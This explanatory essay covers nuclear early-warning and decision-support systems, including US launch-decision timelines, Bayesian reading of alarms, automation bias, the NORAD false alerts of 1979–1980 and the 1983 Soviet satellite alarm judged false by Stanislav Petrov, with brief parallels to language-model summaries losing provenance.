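# AI decision support in military crises and the evidence from automated warning systems

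## Warning systems, decision aids and the time available in a crisis

Armed forces have used computers to warn of attack, and to help commanders respond to it, since the 1950s. Early in that decade the United States began to develop SAGE, a network of 24 command centres whose computers sorted radar data on Soviet bombers and directed aircraft and missiles to intercept them. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) puts its cost at about three times that of the Manhattan Project. The spread of long-range missiles in the 1960s made SAGE obsolete, but nuclear-armed states still depend on its successors, which look for missiles. In the 2020s armed forces also began to work through intelligence reports with language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions, summarise and draft. How far the record of warning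 systems applies to language models depends on what each kind of aid does and how it fails.

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches and tell commanders where the missiles are heading. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. A decision-support system processes data and offers an assessment or recommendation, such as a ranked list of targets, which a person can accept or reject. It can rank targets badly even when its data are accurate. A language model that summarises documents does not detect events and need not recommend anything. Its typical errors are adding statements that no source supports and leaving out qualifications such as "possibly" or "according to one informant". Real installations combine these functions; SAGE, for instance, tracked bombers and helped to direct the defence.

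People were condensing material for hurried readers before any of this software existed. A military aide follows the US president everywhere with a book of prepared nuclear strike options. Knight-Boyle (2025) recounts in *All the King's Weapons* that Jimmy Carter found the book too dense for a quick decision, and that planners then cut it down to a simple menu, which meant deciding what a president could do without.

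### From launch to the president

The American warning chain is the best documented, though the public figures come largely from outside analysts and former officials because the government classifies some of the details. The table follows Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) and assumes an attack by Russian land-based missiles. In the table, NORAD is the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command is the command in charge of American nuclear forces.

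| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to warning crews |
| 4 | Crews at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
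| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

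On this timetable, the president hears the options at about the time radars first detect the missiles. Knight-Boyle points out that a president in a hurry could therefore order a launch on satellite evidence alone. Blair notes that senior officials sometimes fail to join the conference in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described a more gradual process to Knight-Boyle, in which officers check the warning against other intelligence and bring in more senior people step by step. Even in that account, a massive surprise attack would probably bring the president onto the line at once.

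Estimates of the time left for the decision vary. Blair's schedule allows seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it below ten, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. No real attack has ever tested the process, and the range of estimates reflects how little outsiders can know about it.

Submarines leave even less time because they can fire from much closer. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time at about 30 minutes for missiles from Russian territory and perhaps half that for missiles from the sea; Sankaran puts the shortest flights at eight minutes. In Blair's timeline, the president's briefing ends at minute 10, and the first American missile leaves its silo about five minutes after the order. If a warhead lands at minute 15, those two steps take up the whole flight, leaving no time to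 deliberate. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) similarly find, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, that decision time ranges from as much as half an hour, in an optimistic case, down to effectively zero for a submarine-launched missile.

### Why launch under attack makes the minutes matter

All these deadlines assume that the president wants to keep the option of launching under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads land. A president who is prepared to absorb the attack first can wait for nuclear explosions, the best possible evidence that the attack is real.

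The option of firing on warning exists mainly because land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran those missiles, already favoured it as the best answer to Soviet submarines that might strike the silos. The National Security Archive (2019) published excerpts from that history, along with records of how the Carter and Reagan administrations wrote the option into US war plans. Another concern is that if the president dies before acting, it will be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor (Carnegie Endowment, 2019).

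In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) favoured keeping the ability to launch nuclear missiles quickly. Their main reason was deterrence, since an enemy has less to gain from striking first if it knows that US missiles may be launched before its own warheads arrive. They accepted that short deadlines raise the risk of miscalculation, and proposed reducing that risk with better warning, better-prepared advisers and clearer displays of information for the president. Defenders of the option also argue that a president is not obliged to use it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which sets out both sides of the debate.

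One argument against launching on warning is that nobody can recall a missile in flight. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, also question the military need for it, citing simulations in which hundreds of silo-based missiles survive a Russian first strike. They favour a delayed launch order, which the president could cancel if the warning proved false and which crews would carry out if the president died. They concede that an attacker might feed false signs of an attack to several warning systems at once, wait for the delayed order and then cut communications before the president could cancel it.

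The argument about surviving missiles looks strong, and submarines at sea make it stronger. It is a weaker response to the fear of losing the president or the communications network, because a surviving missile is useless without an order to launch it. That fear is probably the better reason for the short deadline.

Barrett and colleagues modelled how extra minutes of decision time would change the yearly chance that either the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate fell from 0.9% to 0.3%. These figures deserve little weight, because the model's 90% range before any such change runs from 0.02% to 7%. The fall is also partly built into the model, which assumes, reasonably, that crews resolve more alarms when they have more time.

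### False alarms and missed attacks

Warning satellites detect the infrared light from a missile's exhaust, but solar glare or the aurora can occasionally produce a similar signal. Someone therefore has to set an alarm threshold, which is how bright and long a signal must be to count as a launch. Lowering the threshold catches more faint and brief launches but also causes more false alarms. Only a better sensor or an additional one can reduce both false alarms and missed launches.

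Strategic Command acknowledged this in a 2011 instruction on missile warning, which it released in redacted form in 2018. Hayes (2026) reports in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that the instruction describes the rate of anomalous reports as something operators can adjust but never eliminate. It also balances speed against false reports differently for different users. Missiles fired at troops within a region may land very soon, and a false report there may cause no more than a needless rush to the shelters. Regional commanders therefore put speed first and accept more false reports. For an attack on North America, where the reply might be nuclear, the instruction requires warning to be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks this is unrealistic because real information usually arrives degraded.

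Penalties also give an operator in doubt good reason to report. Under the rules for regional warning, failing to report a launch counts as mission failure, whereas a false report calls for a prompt cancellation message. In peacetime the operator must take two separate actions to release a warning, which guards against slips, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. The instruction is old and Strategic Command may have replaced it, but the pressure to drop a check when time is short remains.

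False indications of attack were once routine. Each year from 1977 to 1983, US officers held between 43 and 255 conferences to examine apparent signs of attack, according to figures used by Barrett and colleagues. They moved up to the next level, a threat assessment conference, only six times in those seven years, a period that included the false alerts of 1979 and 1980.

### What an alarm is worth

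How far a commander should believe an alarm depends on the system's error rates and on the prior probability, meaning how likely an attack was before the warning arrived. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes odds of 1 to 999:

**odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio**

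The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, divided by the chance of an alarm if there is none.

A hypothetical warning system detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false alarm in an hour without an attack. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900, so an alarm is very strong evidence of an attack. But if the prior probability of an attack in a given hour is 1 in a million in calm times, the odds after an alarm are 9,900 to 999,999, or roughly 1 to 101, and the chance that an attack is under way is about 1%. A million such hours would contain, on average, one attack and about 100 false alarms.

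Now suppose that a crisis has raised the prior probability of an attack to 1 in 1,000, while the warning system's accuracy is unchanged. The same alarm now gives odds of 9,900 to 999, nearly 10 to 1, so the chance of attack is about 91%. A million hours of such a crisis would contain 1,000 attacks, 990 of them with an alarm, and the same 100 or so false alarms as before.

The same arithmetic shows what happens when somebody moves the threshold. All the figures below are invented, and the middle row repeats the example.

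| Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real in calm (prior 1 in 1,000,000) | Chance that an alarm is real in crisis (prior 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 hours (about nine a year) | 0.1% | 50% |
| Middle | 99% | 1 in 10,000 hours (about one a year) | 1% | 91% |
| High | 90% | 1 in 100,000 hours (about one in 11 years) | 8% | 99% |

With the high threshold, each alarm is much more believable, but the system misses one attack in ten. A government that fears a disarming first strike may well reject the high threshold for that reason.

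The prior probability of a nuclear attack in the next hour is the weakest part of this calculation, because nobody can look it up and in a crisis frightened people have to judge it. If they put it at 1 in 1,000 when 1 in 100,000 would be right, they will think an alarm means a 91% chance of attack when the chance is about 9%. They may also require less evidence. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods both countries wait for warnings from satellites as well as radars, and that under high tension a warning from either is enough. Other analysts, whose view the Congressional Research Service summarises, think a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, though this may depend on the president.

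### When a second source counts

A second source provides independent confirmation if its errors do not share a cause with those of the first. Suppose a radar with the same invented error rates as the satellite system also reports an attack. If its errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to give about 98 million (9,900 × 9,900). Even with a prior probability of 1 in a million, the two alarms together mean a 99% chance of attack.

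That multiplication is valid only if the two systems' false alarms are independent. Otherwise, the calculation must use the rate at which the radar gives a false alarm when the satellite system has already given one. Suppose that rate is 1 in 100 because both systems feed the same unreliable computer. The radar's report then multiplies the odds by 99 instead of 9,900, and the two alarms together mean about a 50% chance of attack. If the rate is 1 in 2, the radar's report only doubles the odds, raising the chance of attack from about 1% to about 2%. If the two systems always give false alarms together, the second alarm adds no evidence of an attack.

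The US warning system uses "dual phenomenology". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Glare that fools an infrared sensor should leave a radar unaffected. But data from both sources can pass through shared computers or communications, where Falcone and colleagues worry that attackers could insert false data. Regional and national warning also use the same satellites, as Hayes observes, so an alert from one does not confirm an alert from the other. The network sends each warning message over both a fast path and a slower, hardier one, and software at the receiving centre has to delete the duplicate.

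Five intelligence reports that all rest on one intercepted message amount to one piece of evidence, and a summary of them adds no further evidence, whether a person or a language model writes it. Readers of the summary can tell that the reports share a source only if it preserves the provenance of each statement, meaning the record of where it came from and how people or software changed it along the way.

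### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Even when a system's error rates are well understood, the person who receives its output may misjudge it. Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer reports an attack because the screen shows one, although the other sensors detect nothing. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst never opens a report because its summary contained nothing alarming. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. For example, an officer who has seen too many false alarms may dismiss a real one. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite alarm false in 1983, showed neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion, because he rejected advice that was wrong.

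Experiments have measured how often people make such errors, but the rarity of attacks is itself a reason to expect automation bias in missile warning. A system that outputs "no attack" is right almost every time, and Falcone and colleagues argue that this long run of correct answers leads operators to overrate it. The run is poor evidence about the system's alarms, since a system can be right through thousands of quiet nights and still be wrong about most of its alarms. Falcone and colleagues add that software that gives only a verdict moves operators further from the raw data. Keeping a human in the loop, so that a person must approve an action before it happens, protects against a mistaken alarm only if that person can see the data behind the alarm and has time to examine them.

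## The false missile alerts in the United States in 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 and June 1980, crews in American command posts had to decide whether the hundreds or thousands of Soviet missiles on their screens were real. A simulated attack that had entered the live warning system caused the November alert, and a failed computer component caused the June alert. Each time, the crews concluded within minutes that there was no attack, although some aircraft took off or started their engines.

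Most of the evidence comes from official sources. Hart and Goldwater, both members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, investigated the June 1980 alerts for the committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, covered the computers in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), from the National Security Archive, adds declassified memos in which officials were often less confident than they were in public.

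### Alert conferences and the official counts

Four command posts watched for missiles. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The other two were at the Pentagon and at its alternate site in Maryland. Infrared satellites and the newest coastal radars, which scanned for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four. Other radars sent data only to NORAD, which analysed all the data and sent its results to the other three posts. Duty officers at those posts could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with some of the original sensor data.

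If anything looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts held a telephone conference. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference and give counts for the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Evaluate the data | 3,703 routine; 147 on possible threats to North America |
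| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and begin steps to protect forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Deal with a threat that persists | None, then or earlier |

The total of 3,850 is a count of conferences, not of false alarms. A routine conference meant that a sensor had picked up a real physical event, such as a natural source of infrared light, or that somebody had changed a sensor's position or settings. The other 147 conferences (78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980) dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Neither category includes false messages from computers or communications equipment. NORAD kept no record of those before June 1980, and its officers could only estimate that they happened two or three times a year.

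The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. Those of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 originated in the computers. The conference of 15 March 1980 followed a real launch of four missiles, which Soviet submarine crews had fired in training from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

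William Odom, who wrote that memo, was military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The Pentagon had woken him at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 for the remaining conference. A west-coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules called for a further type of conference, NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). The duty officer considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "chilling" to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left.

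Senators Hart and Goldwater attribute the October alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made this explanation less probable. Investigators may have found better evidence for it later, but the senators do not give any.

Even the count of four threat assessment conferences is disputed. GAO lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but this is probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, places the event below the level of a threat assessment conference.

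### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, staff at Cheyenne Mountain were testing software with a simulation of a third world war. They had meant to run it on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. Instead, the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display, and the computers automatically sent the warning to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

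The defence secretary, Harold Brown, reconstructed the next few minutes in a memo to President Carter, which Odom prepared for Brzezinski to pass on (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and a senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the warning did not match the data coming directly from the sensors, and NORAD's staff noticed inconsistencies after about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected no missiles, though both were working.

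The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD gave its assessment that no attack was under way. Brown told Carter that the conference had judged the threat false in less than six minutes. Both accounts may be right, since officers could have agreed that the data were false before NORAD formally said so.

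By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defence secretary was aboard. Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. In a secret memo written within two weeks, Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his memo is better evidence than a later summary. Later writers may have merged this incident with the events of June 1980, when bomber crews did go to their aircraft.

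After four months of tests, official investigators could not reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, reported this to the Air Force chief of staff and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers had reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. Somewhere on the way to the live display, the data had lost their identification as an exercise. A report written by a language model can similarly omit where its information came from.

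### 3 June 1980: missiles made of stray digits

The problems of June 1980 began on 28 May, when a screen at Strategic Air Command falsely showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, a screen at the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that nobody had raised an alert because the display was so brief, and that NORAD had begun a technical investigation.

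Six days later, in the early hours of 3 June, false missile warnings appeared again. The timetable below combines Brown's account, Hart and Goldwater's account, and a chronology by a NORAD officer, Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds; NORAD tells SAC that it sees no launches |
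| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| Soon after | SAC's screen clears; the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference; shortly afterwards a display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed |
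| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The displays fed directly by the sensors were therefore the most important check, but the nonsensical numbers also helped. A fault that sent every post the same plausible attack would have been harder to dismiss, as NORAD's staff found in the first minute of the November simulation.

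The alert continued after staff recognised the error. Although everyone already thought the data were false, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggers protective measures, so Pacific Command's aircraft took off. Hart and Goldwater put the take-off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, while Budura's chronology puts it slightly before. The aircraft stayed in the air for several hours.

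The national airborne command post in Washington had also taxied into position for take-off. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, it stopped there because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold.

In a well-known story about these alerts, Odom rang Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, told the story in a memoir. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, since the November alert came later in the morning, and so do the missile numbers. But Gates also blames exercise tapes, which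 fits November. The story probably blends the two alerts and is weak evidence for how close Carter came to receiving a call.

### 6 June 1980: the error returns

To find the fault, NORAD's engineers ran the computers exactly as they had been set up on 3 June, still connected to the other command posts. They also added software meant to catch the error, but it failed on the afternoon of 6 June, when SAC's screen falsely showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds the Pentagon's screen showed six and the alternate post's showed 2,020.

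Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon called a missile display conference. About three and a half minutes after the first display, NORAD formally stated that there was no attack, and the conference ended half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC kept its crews on alert until minute 17.

The response was much quicker than on 3 June, partly because the command posts had kept a telephone line open between them since then. Although the same system had produced the same kind of error three days earlier, the crews went to their aircraft because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack. Aircraft on the ground might have only minutes to escape. Brown accepted this as a consequence of no longer keeping armed bombers in the air, as SAC had done in the 1950s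 and 1960s.

### The faults and the repairs

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled them. In June, a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different parts of the message and for different command posts. A count of zero could then appear as 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

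NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD's staff also had no display of what they were sending to others. When SAC telephoned on 3 June, the staff could report the sensor readings but could not see the message that had caused the alarm.

The chip is a likely cause, though some doubt remains. Stray 2s do not obviously explain the false counts of 9,000 missiles on 28 May and six on 6 June. Brown later wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

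The repairs went well beyond a new chip:

- NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software while engineers worked on the main system.
- It replaced the zero-filled attack warning with an ordinary line-test message that contained no missile numbers.
- New programs traced each message through its preparation, to make sure that what went out matched what had come in.
- NORAD's command post gained a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real attack warning went out.
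- SAC's duty officer now had, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer calculates a short check value from all the digits of a message and sends it with the message. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and if a digit has changed, the two values will almost certainly differ. The check detects transmission errors, but it cannot show that the original message was true. The simulated attack of November would have passed because the computers would have transmitted it accurately.

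To prevent that kind of error, NORAD separated testing from live operation by building a $16 million test centre outside Cheyenne Mountain, with equipment equivalent to the live system's. The centre began working in September 1980, more than ten months after the November alert.

### Did the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had "worked properly" in June because people caught the machines' errors. They rejected any suggestion that the United States had come close to nuclear war. An opinion article in Warrior Maven, a defence publication, relies on their report to argue that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated, and stresses that nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference. Brown went further in *False Missile Alerts* (June 1980), saying that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance"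 of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

Other officials were more alarmed. GAO's auditors wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Even Brown had told Carter in a memo on 7 June 1980 that the situation was "very serious" and that the failures weakened his confidence in the computers. He also promised to be "brutally honest internally" while keeping publicity to a minimum, so his more reassuring statements a few days later, written to help Carter answer questions, should carry somewhat less weight.

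The best-known critic is Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treats the alerts as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen now and then in systems with many closely connected parts. A backup or safety check is another part, so it can fail or interact with the rest in ways its designers did not foresee. Adding safeguards may therefore cause new accidents.

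The events of June 1980 fit this argument well. The false attack warnings were carried by line-check messages, a safeguard against broken communications. The threat assessment conference of 3 June was meant to reassure everyone but led to an aircraft taking off. On 6 June, the search for the fault set off another alert.

The record also supports the defenders of redundancy on a more important point. In both November and June, officers rejected the warning because satellites and radars whose data did not pass through the faulty equipment showed no attack. Without direct displays of that data, SAC would have had only NORAD's word by telephone to weigh against the numbers NORAD was sending to its screens. Some extra safeguards caused false alarms, but the ones that exposed them carried sensor data to officers by a separate path.

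That separation was incomplete, because the older radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles on 28 May and 3 June, it listed those radars as the source, and SAC's officers could not check the radar data directly. They had to reason that so many launches would also have shown up on the satellites.

Sagan also worries about what might have happened in worse circumstances, such as a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. The official counts allow a rough estimate of the chance that a false alarm would coincide with a missile test. If the 147 possibly threatening detections fell at random over the 18 months and each took ten minutes to resolve, a half-hour false alarm would have had about a 0.7% chance of overlapping with one. That chance is small for any single alarm, but it would rise if a crisis led the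 Soviet Union to exercise its forces more often.

Political tension would probably matter more, because it makes officers consider an attack more likely even before an alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension. By June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse, yet the crews still rejected the alarms quickly. This counts somewhat against Sagan, but a year of bad relations is a much milder test than a week in which both countries expect war.

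The Soviet side could also react to American precautions. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter after the November alert that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. It may have been that too, but in June 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind. A US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Hart and Goldwater call the order to start engines prudent but do not consider how it might have looked to the Soviets.

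They do raise the opposite danger, of failing to respond to a real attack. They noticed "an air of confusion" on 3 June after the crews had identified the data as false, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown also feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. No attack occurred in these 18 months, so the events did not test this danger.

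### What the military learned

Sagan also argues that organisations learn poorly from near misses, because officials would rather blame a cheap chip or a careless individual than the way they designed and ran the system. Events in the months between the alerts give this argument a good deal of support. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but the request failed for lack of money. After the November alert, Brown assured Carter that a repeat was now impossible, because nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning.

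The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data was mistaken for real data twice more within four months, on consecutive days. On 5 March a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test. The Joint Chiefs' draft attributes the error to the operator, but a Pentagon official, in a memo in the same file, blames a wrong instruction from a station in the United States. On both days a general was watching the test, NORAD quickly identified the error, and no forces reacted. All participants in the 6 March test had also received 72 hours' notice. Brown's precaution therefore limited the consequences but did not prevent the errors.

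The official explanations also contained errors. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a cable for briefing NATO allies, attributes the November fighter launch to an earlier alert. Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

Some people inside the government shared Sagan's distrust of organizations investigating themselves. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski in June 1980 to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". Another White House memo, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, opposes a study because it might turn the system into a "circus". The Pentagon did bring in civilian computer experts, and Congress made its own inquiries.

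The lessons the military learned were mostly specific. In June 1980, no fighters took off and the national airborne command post stayed on the ground, and the repairs dealt directly with the routes by which the false data had travelled. More general weaknesses lasted longer. GAO had been calling for a reliable power supply for the Cheyenne Mountain computers since before the June alerts. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO staff testimony from September 1985, reported that the system still used incompatible computers and that an uninterruptible power supply would not be ready until November.

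## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the KGB's computer model of war risk

In 1983 the Soviet Union used two very different computer systems to warn of an American nuclear attack. One processed satellite data and could report a missile launch within minutes. On 26 September it reported five missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, used the other system, a model that turned tens of thousands of facts about the two countries into a score of Soviet strength. Analysts took a low score as a sign that the United States might be tempted to strike. Officers could compare a satellite alarm with radar data but had no similar check on the score.

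Evidence about both systems is much thinner than evidence about the American alerts of 1979 and 1980. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) calls the documentary record of Soviet accidents virtually nonexistent. Historians depend mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

### How the satellites detected launches

Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet Union added satellites to extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. Each satellite in the system, named Oko ("eye"), followed a long, narrow 12-hour orbit that ranged from 1,200 km to about 32,000 km above the Earth. Once a day it reached its highest point over northern Europe, from which the American missile fields were at the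 edge of the visible Earth.

American warning satellites look down on the Earth's whole surface, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains. The Soviet designers chose a sideways view to reduce false alarms. From that angle, a rising missile soon stands out against black space, and a long stretch of air absorbs much of the sunlight reflected from clouds or the ground before it reaches the satellite.

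A filter probably also reduced interference from sunlight. Forden and colleagues infer that the sensors picked up infrared light at 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust glow strongly at those wavelengths, while the same gases in cold air absorb sunlight. But the air also hides the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 km at the shorter wavelength or 30 to 40 km at the longer one. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning in exchange for fewer false alarms.

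The satellites sent their raw data to the ground, where a computer assessed whether a signal was a launch. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), the designers were particularly proud that a computer made that assessment instead of a person. The crew could still look at the picture from the sensors.

### Why sunlight looked like a launch

On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was close to its highest point. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have led to the Sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one place. But when the Sun, clouds and satellite line up like this, which can happen near the autumn equinox, clouds can act as mirrors and send the satellite a far stronger beam. High clouds would also have been above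 most of the air that normally absorbs the light. The viewing angle that usually suppressed sunlight therefore made it much brighter. As one cloud after another reflected the light, the computer reported one launch, then a second, and eventually five.

Forden and colleagues calculated the alignment, but they acknowledge that their account of the clouds is a guess. Two later events fit their explanation. According to Podvig, a Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, providing independent confirmation when sunlight dazzled the other satellites.

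### What Petrov saw and reported

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre south of Moscow that operated the Oko satellites. He knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. Oko had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

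Just after midnight a siren went off. Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025) quotes Petrov's later recollection that he "just sat there for a few seconds", staring at a big red screen with the word "LAUNCH" on it. A few minutes later the computer reported more launches and raised the warning to "missile attack". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also could not see any launches in the satellite's picture. Petrov then reported to the next command centre that he judged the alarm false.

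The computer passed the alarm up automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, which would have relayed any launch order. On Podvig's account, Petrov's contribution was to follow it with his own judgement, which contradicted the computer's. Retellings often suggest that he kept the alarm to himself. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that he did not report an incoming attack, and Forden and colleagues write that he took no action.

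Much of the story depends on what Petrov said years later, mainly to David Hoffman, a *Washington Post* journalist who published the fullest version in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

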